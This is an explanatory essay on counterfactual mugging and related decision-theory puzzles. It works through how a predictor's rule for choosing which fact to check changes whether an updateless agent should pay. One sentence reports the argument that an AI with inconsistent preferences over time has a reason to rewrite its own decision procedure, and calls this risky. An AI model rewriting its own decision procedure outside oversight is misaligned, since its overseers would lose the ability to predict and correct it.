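# How a predictor picks the fact in a counterfactual bargain, and when an agent should pay

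## The bargain and the theories that judge it

In a counterfactual bargain, a reliable and honest predictor, often called Omega in the literature, checks some fact, such as how a coin landed. If the fact came out one way, the predictor asks an agent for money. If it came out the other way, the predictor gives the agent a much larger sum, provided it forecasts that the agent would have paid if asked. An agent that pays gets nothing in return, but agents disposed to pay can do better on average than agents that are not. Theories of rational choice differ on whether the agent should pay.

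The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, which was posted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The predictor has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails. It asks the agent for $100 and says that on heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Nesov stipulates that the predictor never lies, that it can work out what the agent would do in a situation that never arises, and that the two will not meet again. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so there is no large set of parallel worlds in which it landed heads and another version of the agent collected the money.

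The toss leads either to the asked branch, where the predictor asks the agent for money, or to the reward branch, where it may give the agent money. Before the toss, each branch has probability one half. An agent's policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does for every input it might receive, and only two policies matter here.

| Policy | Tails (asked branch) | Heads (reward branch) | Average before the toss |
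|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The top right-hand figure is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. By that measure, paying is much better than refusing. But the agent hears the offer after the toss and knows that the coin fell tails, so the heads column no longer applies. Paying costs a certain $100, refusing costs nothing, and no later event will repay the money.

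If the agent had been warned, it could have committed itself to paying. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay the predictor $100, which makes paying cheaper than refusing. His agent had no warning, so it has no such contract. LessWrong's reference entry on the problem reports general agreement that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so. People disagree only about whether an agent that never had the chance to commit should pay.

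One commenter under Nesov's post defended paying by reversing the story. In this version, the predictor tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but its simulation of you refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the commenter argued that being that sort of person means paying when you are asked. Another commenter disagreed, because the coin has already landed and the two outcomes are no longer equally likely. He also pointed out that the game is played only once. If it were repeated, almost any theory would favour paying, because paying today could raise the chance of a reward tomorrow.

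### Newcomb's problem

The bargain descends from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it as follows. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if it forecast that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has since left.

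People who take only box B (one-boxers) point out that they nearly always leave rich. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they average $990,000, while people who take both boxes (two-boxers) average $11,000. Two-boxers reply that box B is already full or empty, and that taking box A as well adds $1,000 either way. The post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* notes that even committed two-boxers would bind themselves to taking one box if they could do so before the predictor examined them.

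Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging have the same structure. A forecast of the agent's choice determines whether a large sum is paid, the choice cannot physically affect the forecast, and an agent that could commit early would commit to the option that later looks wasteful. They differ in who benefits. The one-boxer who forgoes $1,000 usually gets the million, whereas the agent that pays $100 on tails gets nothing, since the $10,000 is paid only if the coin lands heads. LessWrong's entry calls Newcomb's problem "all-upside" and counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside", meaning that the gains go to other possible selves. Someone can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and refuse to pay Nesov's predictor without contradiction.

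### Four decision theories

Under all four of the theories that matter most here, an agent should maximise expected utility. For each option, it weights the value of every outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. The theories differ over which probabilities to use, because they differ over what the agent should imagine when it considers choosing an option. Yudkowsky and Soares write three of them as near-identical formulas, which makes the differences easy to see. In these formulas, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and a is an act.

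Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent picks the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets the act and recomputes only what the act causes. In Newcomb's problem, the act can't affect what is in box B, so a CDT agent holds the chance of a full box constant and takes both boxes. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has already seen tails and paying would only cause it to lose $100, so it refuses.

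Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent maximises E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x), so it chooses the act that would be the best news to receive. An EDT agent takes one box because doing so is excellent news about box B. It also refuses to pay Nesov's predictor. Paying is strong evidence that the predictor forecast payment, but the agent has already conditioned on tails, where the forecast doesn't affect how much money it gets. The only news left is whether the agent is $100 poorer.

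CDT and EDT are both updateful, meaning the agent chooses the act that is best by the probabilities it holds after the observation. Either kind of agent would have agreed before the toss to pay, but would refuse after it. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between what the agent would choose for its future self and what that self chooses. The entry treats it as a practical problem for AI, because a system in this position has a reason to rewrite its own decision procedure, which is risky.

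Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor's model of the agent also computes or approximates. It then asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working on the same sum. Neither affects the other, yet it makes no sense to imagine one of them correctly giving a different answer while the other stays the same. In simplified notation, the agent maximises E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)), intervening on the function's output, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on the physical act. The forecast then changes with the choice, so an FDT agent takes one box. Its choice on the fair coin needs more care and is discussed below.

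FDT requires an agent to suppose that a function returned a different output from the one it does return. A function that returns "refuse" on some input does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it returned "pay" means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares, who invented FDT, call the lack of a good theory of such suppositions its main drawback compared with CDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, presses the point harder in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He observes that anything follows from a false mathematical statement by ordinary proof, so FDT needs some other way to work out what would be the case if the function had behaved differently. Most readers can supply the intended answer in Newcomb's problem, but this is harder when the coin is also a piece of mathematics.

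Wei Dai set out the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), five months after Nesov's post. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by the probabilities it held before any observation, and then follows it. Dai used counterfactual mugging as his first worked example and wrote it as a short program. The agent's balance starts at $100. On tails (using Nesov's sides of the coin, which Dai swaps), the program runs the agent's decision procedure and subtracts $100 if the output is to pay. On heads, it runs the predictor's forecast of that procedure and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that the agent pays. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves $100 either way. The agent therefore pays, because paying is better by $4,950 on average.

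The agent knows it has seen tails, but it still counts the heads run of the program in this calculation. It uses its input to find its place in the program and leaves the weights on the two runs unchanged. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Dai requires only that choosing to pay make a forecast of payment sufficiently more likely. Evaluated before the toss, paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point added to the chance of a favourable forecast is worth $50, so any increase above one point is enough.

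### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

In Dai's first version, now usually called UDT1, the agent still chose outputs one at a time, picking the best one for each input it received. Dai had assumed that this would be enough to produce good overall strategies, because the agent takes account of the other places where the same algorithm runs. *UDT1.01* quotes a passage from his February 2010 follow-up post that reports an apparent counterexample. To fix the problem, UDT 1.1 has the agent pick a complete policy first.

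A coordination game shows why the repair was necessary. Two copies of an agent each see a number, 1 for one copy and 2 for the other, and both win a prize if one answers A and the other answers B. If each copy chooses a letter after seeing its number, it has no reason to prefer either letter without knowing what the other copy will do, so both may well say A. An agent that instead chooses a single rule covering both numbers picks "A on 1, B on 2", and the copies give different answers by following it.

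McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the corrected procedure formally. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it implements f, and U(E) is the value of that history. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total, and on receiving input X it returns f*(X). No input enters the sum. The observation does its only work at the end, when the agent reads off the entry for X.

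UDT1 and UDT 1.1 agree for the fair coin. The only input that requires a decision is the request for $100 after tails, so choosing the best output for that input is the same as choosing the best policy.

The distinction does matter for FDT. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred formalisation ranges over policies. An agent that applies FDT this way, using its probabilities from before the toss, compares the two rows of the table above and pays, just as a UDT agent does. An agent that instead applies FDT to its single act, after adding "the coin fell tails" to its model of the world, gives the reward branch probability zero. Varying the output of its decision function still changes the forecast, but the forecast no longer affects how much money it expects, so the agent refuses.

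The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print lies between these two. It ranges over acts, but the agent uses the variable for its own output on what it saw instead of conditioning on the observation. In their example, a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes, the agent sees the million in box B and still leaves the $1,000 behind, because if its function returned "take both" on seeing a full box, it would most likely be looking at an empty one. If the same formula is applied to Nesov's coin with the probability of heads still at one half, paying has an expected value of $4,950. So an agent using FDT over policies pays, while an agent using FDT over acts pays only if it has not already updated its probabilities on the result of the toss. Whether an agent should update on known facts in this way is a separate dispute, which is sharper when the fact is mathematical.

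Judging a policy by prior probabilities also has a drawback, which another commenter on Nesov's post showed by inventing a rival predictor. The rival gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Nesov's predictor, and asks nothing of anyone. Let p be the chance of meeting the rival and 1 − p the chance of meeting Nesov's predictor. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying averages (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing averages p × $10,000, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. One can fairly make p small, because the rival is contrived and an agent facing Nesov's predictor has good evidence of that predictor and none of the rival. But the updateless agent still needs more than the terms of the offer, because paying is worth $4,950 only on some assumption about which predictors exist and how they behave.

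### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In September 2009 Nesov published a second version, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which replaces the coin toss with arithmetic. The predictor says it has found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, it asks the agent for $100. Had the digit been odd, it would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit. A mathematical statement used this way is called a logical coin. Its truth was always fixed, but an agent that has not worked out the digit can reasonably treat odd and even as equally likely. Nesov thought the two versions were essentially the same and leaned towards paying in both, though he was unsure whether human preferences still give weight to the other outcome once a person has learned the answer.

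Replacing the coin toss with a digit of pi creates a difficulty. An ordinary observer cannot know the result of a coin toss before it happens, but the predictor may already have calculated the digit when it offers the bargain. A commenter objected that a predictor that knew the 10,000th digit beforehand could reliably extract money from anyone who pays. Nesov answered that, as in the original problem, the predictor's decision to run the game does not depend on the game's parameters, and that the predictor is not trying to win. This repairs the thought experiment by adding a condition, but an agent that receives such an offer has to ask whether the condition holds.

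Suppose two predictors each offer an agent the same bargain about the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. The first predictor chose the position by drawing a random number between 1 and 1,000,000, and it set the terms before computing the digit. The second searched a printed table of the digits of pi for an even digit, stopped at the 10,000th, and then set the terms. Each predictor now tells its agent the terms and that the digit is even.

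Both predictors tell the truth, forecast the agent equally well, and would honour the terms. But the predictor that draws lots lands on odd digits about half the time, so over many offers a policy of paying earns an average of about $4,950 per offer. The predictor with the table never bases an offer on an odd digit, so agents with a policy of paying lose $100 to it every time, and no agent ever collects $10,000. A predictor can get the same result with a coin by tossing it in private until it lands tails and only then looking for someone to ask.

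The two differ in the selection rule, the procedure a predictor uses to decide which fact to check, which outcome counts against the agent, and whether to make an offer at all. Under Nesov's terms, the agent learns what the fact was and what each outcome pays, but not why the predictor checked that fact. That reason can change an updateless agent's answer from paying to refusing.

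## Modelling the selection and pricing the offer

To judge an offer, an agent has to work out from the predictor's selection rule how likely it is to be asked to pay (probability q) and how likely it is to be rewarded. It can then compare paying with refusing. The calculations below apply ordinary expected-value arithmetic to Nesov's stakes and do not come from a published source.

A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* explained when q equals the coin's own odds. Even if the predictor knows the result in advance, the agent's odds remain one half, provided the decision to make the bet showed "no dependency on its advance knowledge of the coin". This holds even if the predictor asks for $100 today because of a toss that it has already forecast but will not make for a thousand years. Under this kind of rule, called fair selection, the chance of landing in the asked branch does not depend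 on what the predictor knows about the answer. Fair selection need not give even odds. If the predictor commits to checking whether it rained in a certain town on a certain day, with rain counting against the agent, and rain falls there on 30% of such days, the selection is fair and q is 0.3.

### The break-even point

Let c be the payment and B the reward. Suppose that the predictor forecasts perfectly, that it always ends up in one branch or the other, and that its choice of fact ignores what the agent would do (rules that react to the agent's policy need different sums). The reward branch then has probability 1 − q. A policy of refusing earns nothing in either branch, and a policy of paying earns on average

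(1 − q)B − qc.

Paying is therefore better when (1 − q)B > qc, which rearranges to

q < B/(B + c).

At Nesov's stakes, the break-even value is 10,000/10,100, or about 99.01%. The agent should pay even if it expects to be in the asked branch 99 times out of 100, because paying still gains it $1 on average.

The margin is this wide only because the reward is a hundred times the payment. One commenter on Nesov's post swapped the amounts, so that the predictor gives $100 to agents that would have handed over $10,000. As in the original, an agent that missed the $100 would wish it were the kind that pays, yet nobody would accept that bet on a fair coin. Another commenter replied that the answer depends on how often each case comes up. If the predictor has a one-in-a-billion chance of asking for the $10,000, and otherwise only decides whether to hand out the $100, it is better to be an agent that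 pays. With the amounts swapped, the break-even value of q is 1/101, or just under 1%, which is far below a fair coin's 50% and far above one in a billion.

B and c should measure how much the agent values the money. For an agent that values $10,000 only 20 times as much as $100, the break-even value falls to 20/21, about 95.2%. MBlume's (2009) LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* makes the gain and the loss equal, at 1,000 units of utility each. The break-even value is then exactly one half, so refusing is the better policy if the asked branch is even slightly more likely than the other.

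The inequality matters only to agents that decide using their earlier probabilities. CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once asked, whatever q was, although either would apply the same inequality if it could commit before the predictor picked the fact.

### What different selection rules are worth

Some predictors leave without making an offer, so the probabilities of the two branches may sum to less than one. If a is the chance of a request and r the chance of reaching the reward branch, paying is worth rB − ac per encounter. The break-even formula then uses a/(a + r), the share of requests among the encounters that go ahead, in place of q. The table applies this to fair coins at Nesov's stakes.

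| What the predictor does | Asked branch | Reward branch | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the coin and the losing side, then looks | 1/2 | 1/2 | +$4,950 |
| Looks first, then draws lots for the losing side | 1/2 | 1/2 | +$4,950 |
| Looks, and leaves if the coin favours the agent | 1/2 | 0 | −$50 |
| Tosses until a coin goes against the agent | 1 | 0 | −$100 |
| Looks, then names whichever side came up as the losing side | 1 | 0 | −$100 |
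| Tosses seven coins and presents one that favours the agent, if there is one | 1/128 | 127/128 | +$9,921.09 |

The predictor that picks the losing side by lot knows how the coin fell before it sets the terms. This doesn't harm the agent, because the lot is as likely to make that knowledge help the agent as hurt it. Selection can also help the agent. The predictor in the last row asks for money only when all seven coins have landed against the agent. An agent that it asks has been very unlucky, but under an updateless theory the agent should still pay.

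The predictor that leaves when the coin favours the agent makes every request after a fair toss. Agents who pay it lose because it never rewards them when the coin lands heads. If it left after only some of the heads, paying would remain the better policy until it was leaving after 99% of them.

### Several facts, one of them presented

Suppose a predictor checks k independent facts, each with even odds. If any of them goes against the agent, the predictor presents one that did and asks for $100. Only if all k favour the agent does it present a favourable one and pay $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. The reward branch requires k favourable results in a row, which has probability 2^−k, so q = 1 − 2^−k. Paying is worth

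2^−k × 10,000 − (1 − 2^−k) × 100 = 10,100/2^k − 100.

| Facts checked (k) | Chance of the asked branch | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +$4,950.00 |
| 2 | 75% | +$2,425.00 |
| 4 | 93.75% | +$531.25 |
| 6 | 98.44% | +$57.81 |
| 7 | 99.22% | −$21.09 |
| 10 | 99.90% | −$90.14 |

The best policy changes from paying to refusing when the number of facts rises from six to seven. The agent may be unable to tell which number applies, since in both cases it hears about one ordinary coin that fell tails.

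The formula holds only if the facts are independent. Seven newspaper reports of the same football result amount to one fact, so a predictor gains nothing by checking all seven instead of one. If the facts are independent but have different odds, the chance of the reward branch is the product of each fact's chance of favouring the agent.

The wording of the offer matters because the predictor is honest. Suppose three of its seven coins fell tails and it presents one of them, the fourth coin. It cannot truthfully claim that heads on the fourth coin would have led to the reward branch, because it would then have presented another of the tails. It can truthfully say that it asks for money when the coin it presents has gone against the agent, and rewards the agent when that coin has gone in the agent's favour. Nesov's predictor makes the first kind of claim, about one named coin, and an agent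 that hears only the second kind has less protection.

### Monty Hall and coarsening at random

Each of the seven coins is fair, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that q is one half. People make the same mistake in the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Many people wrongly conclude that switching makes no difference, because they assume the two remaining doors are still equally likely.

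They have left out how the host chooses a door. He never opens the contestant's door, which is door 1, or the one with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others. Let h be the chance that he opens door 3 in that case. Once he opens it, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 1/(1 + h). If he chooses evenly, h is 1/2 and the contestant wins two times in three by switching. The probability is one half only if h is 1, meaning that he opens door 3 whenever he can.

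Grünwald and Halpern argue in *Updating Probabilities* (2003) that people go wrong here because they condition in too small a space. The contestant's "naive space" lists only the places where the car might be. Ordinary conditioning gives the right answer in a "sophisticated space", which lists every combination of where the car is and what the host does. The naive space is good enough under a condition statisticians call coarsening at random (CAR), which Grünwald and Halpern credit to a 1991 paper by Heitjan and Rubin.

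To state it exactly, let a message U be the set of possible worlds in which what the agent hears is true, and suppose the agent hears only true messages. CAR holds if, for every message U that the agent might hear and every pair of worlds w and w′ in U with positive probability,

Pr(hears U | w) = Pr(hears U | w′).

This is equivalent to requiring, for every message U that the agent has some chance of hearing and every world w in U,

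Pr(w | hears U) = Pr(w | U is true).

So conditioning on the content of a message alone is right only if the agent was equally likely to hear it in every world where it is true. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* credits Shafer (1985) with the underlying point that someone who learns a proposition also learns that it was the one they were told, out of all those they might have been told.

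In Monty Hall, opening door 3 amounts to the message "the car is behind door 1 or door 2". The chance of that message is h if the car is behind door 1 and 1 if it is behind door 2, so CAR requires h to be 1. But then the host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3. A contestant who sees door 2 open should be certain the car is behind door 3, so naive conditioning fails for the message "the car is behind door 1 or door 3" instead. Grünwald and Halpern show that if two messages overlap and the agent has some chance of hearing each, CAR cannot hold for both unless the worlds they share have a total probability of 0 or 1.

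A die example shows the size of the error when nobody is acting strategically. In *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015), a speaker rolls a fair die and reports either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. On a 3 or a 4, when both reports would be true, the speaker chooses between them with equal probability. A listener who hears the first report and conditions naively gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. The correct probability is 1/6, because in 6,000 rolls the speaker makes the first report about 3,000 times, and only about 500 of those reports follow a 3.

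The predictor that searches for an unfavourable coin breaks the condition in the same way. With two coins, the statement "coin 1 fell heads" is true whether both fell heads or only the first did. The predictor may make that statement if both fell heads, but never if only the first did, because it then has a tails to present. So an agent that hears how a coin fell also learns something about the search.

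Grünwald and Halpern prove that CAR is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, exactly when the possible messages never overlap. A predictor that names one coin in advance and always reports the result satisfies this, because "heads" and "tails" cannot both be true. They also describe a procedure, CARgen, that guarantees CAR even when messages overlap. It picks a question at random, independently of the facts, and the agent then hears the true answer. Suppose the predictor with seven coins draws lots to decide which one to look at, and reports that coin however it fell. The agent's chance of hearing "coin 4 fell tails" is then the same in every world where coin 4 fell tails, because it equals the chance that the lot picked coin 4. The asked branch therefore has probability one half, and paying is worth $4,950. If the predictor instead looks at all seven coins before choosing which one to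 report, paying is worth −$21.09.

An updateless agent does not condition on the request when it chooses a policy, but it still needs the larger space, because the asked branch is an event in that space. The event combines how the facts turned out with what the predictor did in response. An agent that takes q directly from the coin's odds is pricing the offer in the naive space.

### When the agent does not know the rule

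Usually the agent can only guess at the selection rule. It can assign a probability to each rule it considers possible and average the value of paying across them. This means averaging the chances of the two branches, because averaging a description of the rules, such as the number of facts checked, gives wrong answers. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor searches through k coins and thinks every k from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Paying is a losing policy for 94 of these values, and at the average k, 50.5, it would lose almost exactly $100. But the average chance of the reward branch is 1%, half of which comes from the possibility that k is 1, so paying is worth +$1.

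Now take the simplest doubt an agent might have. With probability f the predictor selects fairly on an even-odds fact, and otherwise it is rigged so that the agent always ends up in the asked branch. A policy of paying is worth

4,950f − 100(1 − f) = 5,050f − 100,

which breaks even at f = 100/5,050, or about 1.98%. The agent should pay unless it was at least 98% sure, before hearing any request, that a predictor of this kind would be rigged. The kind of rigging also matters. If the dishonestly selective predictors toss once and leave on heads, half of them never ask for anything, and break-even falls to 1%.

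Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about how suspicious to be. One thought it would not matter if the predictor had hand-picked every result, so long as the agent had no reason to shift the odds in either direction. This is correct if the agent considers rigging for and against it equally likely, because q is then one half. Another commenter saw a reason to shift the odds, since a predictor presumably wants more money and so seems unlikely to toss a coin that was going to come up heads. A third pointed out that this same predictor leaves millions of dollars in boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so does not seem to mind giving money away. None of them offered a figure for f, but a rough one is often enough at these stakes. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of fair selection should adopt a policy of paying, which is worth $405.

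### Updating on half of the evidence

A subtler mistake can lead an agent to refuse when paying is the better policy. Let f be 3%, and imagine 1,000 meetings with predictors. In 970 of them, the predictor is rigged and asks for $100. In the other 30 it is fair, so about 15 end in a request and 15 in the reward branch. An agent that pays when asked receives 15 × $10,000 = $150,000 and pays 985 × $100 = $98,500. Its net gain is $51,500, or $51.50 per meeting.

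Suppose an agent hears the request and takes it as evidence about the predictor. Rigged predictors always ask and fair ones ask only half the time, so the agent correctly uses Bayes' rule to lower its probability of fair selection from 3% to 15/985, about 1.52%. It then puts the new figure into the pricing formula, gets 4,950 × 0.0152 − 100 × 0.9848 = −$23.10 (before rounding the probabilities), and refuses.

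The $4,950 in that formula is the average over both results of a fair toss, so the agent is treating the coin as though it might still have landed either way. But the request was evidence of rigging only because a fair predictor does not ask on heads, so the agent has already excluded the 15 meetings in which a fair coin fell heads. It then splits the remaining 15 fair meetings, all of which were tails, into seven and a half heads and seven and a half tails, and so counts only half of the rewards.

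An agent can avoid this mistake by updating both probabilities on the request or neither. A UDT agent updates neither, so it values the policy at +$51.50 and pays. A CDT or EDT agent updates both, so it knows that it is in the asked branch whichever kind of predictor it faces, and that paying would only cost it $100. None of the four theories supports updating the probability of fair selection while leaving the coin unresolved. The mistake changes the agent's choice when f is between about 1.98% and 3.88%. Above that range, the agent still pays but undervalues the policy.

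An updateless agent can still use some of what it learns. In the post with equal stakes, MBlume replaces the coin with an urn that holds one marble, red or blue. The predictor looks, and asks for payment if the marble is blue. The agent has spent years investigating the colour, and its estimate has gone up and down. Other people have been running a prediction market on the question without the agent's knowledge, and the predictor now shows the agent a chart of the prices. MBlume asks which of these probabilities belongs in the calculation. One reply pointed out that the calculation needs the odds given that someone filled the urn (or, in the coin version, that the coin was thrown), not the odds given that the agent is now facing a request. Another reply added that looking into the urn after the predictor has revealed the colour doesn't count as information, and compared the problem to hindsight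 bias in court cases, where people have to judge how likely an event was when they already know it happened.

The agent can take the market prices into account because they do not depend on which branch it is in. A final price of 80% for blue could have come before a red marble or a blue one. Suppose the market is well calibrated, the predictor would have checked this urn whatever it held, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do after seeing this same chart. The agent can then choose a separate response for each possible chart, and its best policy is to pay if the final price of blue is below break-even, which is 50% at MBlume's stakes and about 99.01% at Nesov's. An auditor's report on the predictor can change f in the same way if it was published before the predictor picked any facts. The agent cannot use the request this way, because it arrives only in the asked branch.

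### Without probabilities for the rules

An agent may feel unable to put any number on f. Statisticians have methods for updating when nobody knows how the message was selected, but these are less useful for the bargain than for Monty Hall. Van Ommen and colleagues model the choice of message as a game against a quizmaster who tries to make the contestant's prediction as bad as possible. They look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. They acknowledge that real speakers are rarely so hostile, but this limit on the loss holds for any speaker. In Monty Hall, under two common ways of scoring predictions, the method gives probabilities of 1/3 for the contestant's own door and 2/3 for the other, the same as for a host who chooses evenly.

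In the bargain, the worst case is a predictor that always finds an unfavourable fact. Paying then loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so the cautious agent refuses, even if the promised reward is a billion dollars. The quizmaster has much less power, because he can choose what to reveal but can't change the known probability that the car is behind each door. A predictor that is free to choose the fact also controls how often it goes against the agent.

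De Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with Incomplete Observations*, consider every possible selection mechanism without singling out the worst. They accept that the resulting advice will sometimes only partly determine what to do. For the bargain, it would give almost no guidance, since paying could be worth anything from −$100 to +$10,000.

Worst-case reasoning is more useful once the agent knows something about what the predictor knew. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study worst-case decisions as games against a bookie. They attribute some apparent inconsistencies over time to the agent playing different games, against bookies with different information. Hostile predictors can differ in the same way. If a predictor must name an even-odds fact and its losing side before looking, the worst it can do is set q at one half, and paying is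 worth $4,950. If it can look first, it can raise q to 1.

An agent can sometimes justify paying with only a lower limit on f, the chance of fair selection. A paying agent loses at most $100 to a predictor that selects unfairly, so paying is worth at least 5,050f − 100 on average. If the agent is confident that f is at least 5%, it can expect to gain at least $152.50 on average without having to model the predictor's other possible rules. This holds only if the predictor's rule does not depend on the agent's policy, because a predictor that gives money to agents who would refuse can cost a paying agent far more than $100.

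## When the pick depends on what the agent would do

Every predictor in a counterfactual bargain forecasts what the agent would do, because it has to know whether to pay out in the reward branch. It can also use the forecast earlier, to decide whom to approach or which fact to present. An agent can check for this by imagining that it had the opposite policy while the facts stayed the same, and asking whether the predictor would have acted differently before the payout. If the predictor would still have made the same offer about the same fact, with the same losing side, its selection doesn't depend on the forecast.

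If the rule uses the forecast, payers and refusers have different chances of reaching each branch. Paying is still worth rB − ac, but r and a are now a payer's chances of reaching the reward branch and the asked branch. Averages over all agents can be misleading. Suppose a predictor shows payers only coins that went against them, and refusers only coins that went in their favour. If half of all agents are payers, half of the coins it shows are unfavourable, as with fair tosses, but every payer loses $100.

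### Offers made only to payers

A predictor could forecast whether the agent would pay, and leave if the agent would refuse. If the agent would pay, the predictor names the losing side and tosses a fair coin. The forecast determines who gets to play but doesn't affect how the coin lands. Payers average $4,950 and refusers get nothing, exactly as in Nesov's original problem.

A predictor might already know of a fact that counts against the agent and present it only to agents that would pay. An agent that would pay then loses $100 every time, while one that would refuse never hears the offer and loses nothing.

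Choosing the fact according to what the agent would do is therefore harmless unless the predictor also knows the outcome, in which case a payer can lose heavily. Each offer is bad because the predictor knows the outcome, and a predictor that took the same fact to everyone would also cost each payer $100. The forecast changes how many of these offers a payer receives. Suppose a payer is approached by one predictor with a fair coin and n predictors with facts they know to be unfavourable, while a refuser is approached by none of them. Paying then earns 4,950 − 100n dollars on average, which is positive up to n = 49 and negative above that. Predictors that know the outcome risk nothing by asking, so there could easily be more than 49 of them.

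An agent that hears either offer can infer that the predictor expects it to pay. It can still refuse, as a commenter under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* explained. A policy covers even situations that never arise, and a predictor can work out what the agent would do in those too. The policy also affects which situations arise. If an agent would refuse when the predictor already knows the outcome, a perfect predictor never makes it that offer. UDT agents, and FDT agents that choose whole policies, pay the predictor with the fair coin and refuse the one with the known fact. CDT and EDT agents refuse both once asked, so they avoid the $100 loss but also miss the average gain of $4,950.

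Both offers are fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, which differs from fair selection. They informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A predictor that rewards people for what they would do in some other problem, or for following EDT, fails this test, and they accept that no decision theory is safe from such predictors. A predictor that rigs the selection by taking known unfavourable facts to payers still passes, because it responds only to whether the agent would pay.

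Refusing is harder when it would lead to an immediate loss. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has a program that will publish information costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to be paid. CDT and EDT agents pay, because once the program is running they must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. An FDT agent would refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't start the program.

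The FDT agent keeps to this policy even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The two are equal at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that the FDT agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

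Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane. The victim can escape ruin by paying $1, and he says the victim can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail altogether. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also points out that whether FDT agents do better depends on the comparison. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who follow CDT do far better. Over a lifetime FDT agents may do better, because blackmailers tend to leave them alone, but Schwarz says a CDT agent with a vengeful streak would get the same protection.

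### XOR blackmail

CDT and EDT lead to the same choice in all of these cases, but to different choices in XOR blackmail, where the predictor uses both a known fact and a forecast to decide whether to send a letter. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, credit the case to a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein and think cases like it show that EDT is fatally flawed.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two statements is true (an "exclusive or", or XOR): that the house has termites, or that she will pay on receiving the letter. The predictor explains this rule in the letter. The homeowner receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

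Yudkowsky and Soares leave the chance of termites open. If it is 1%, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Both kinds of homeowner lose $10,000 on average to termites. The payer also loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound, which adds $990 on average. If the chance of termites is p, a policy of paying costs (1 − p) × $1,000 more on average than refusing. The size of the termite damage doesn't affect this difference, because the predictor's letter can't change whether there are termites.

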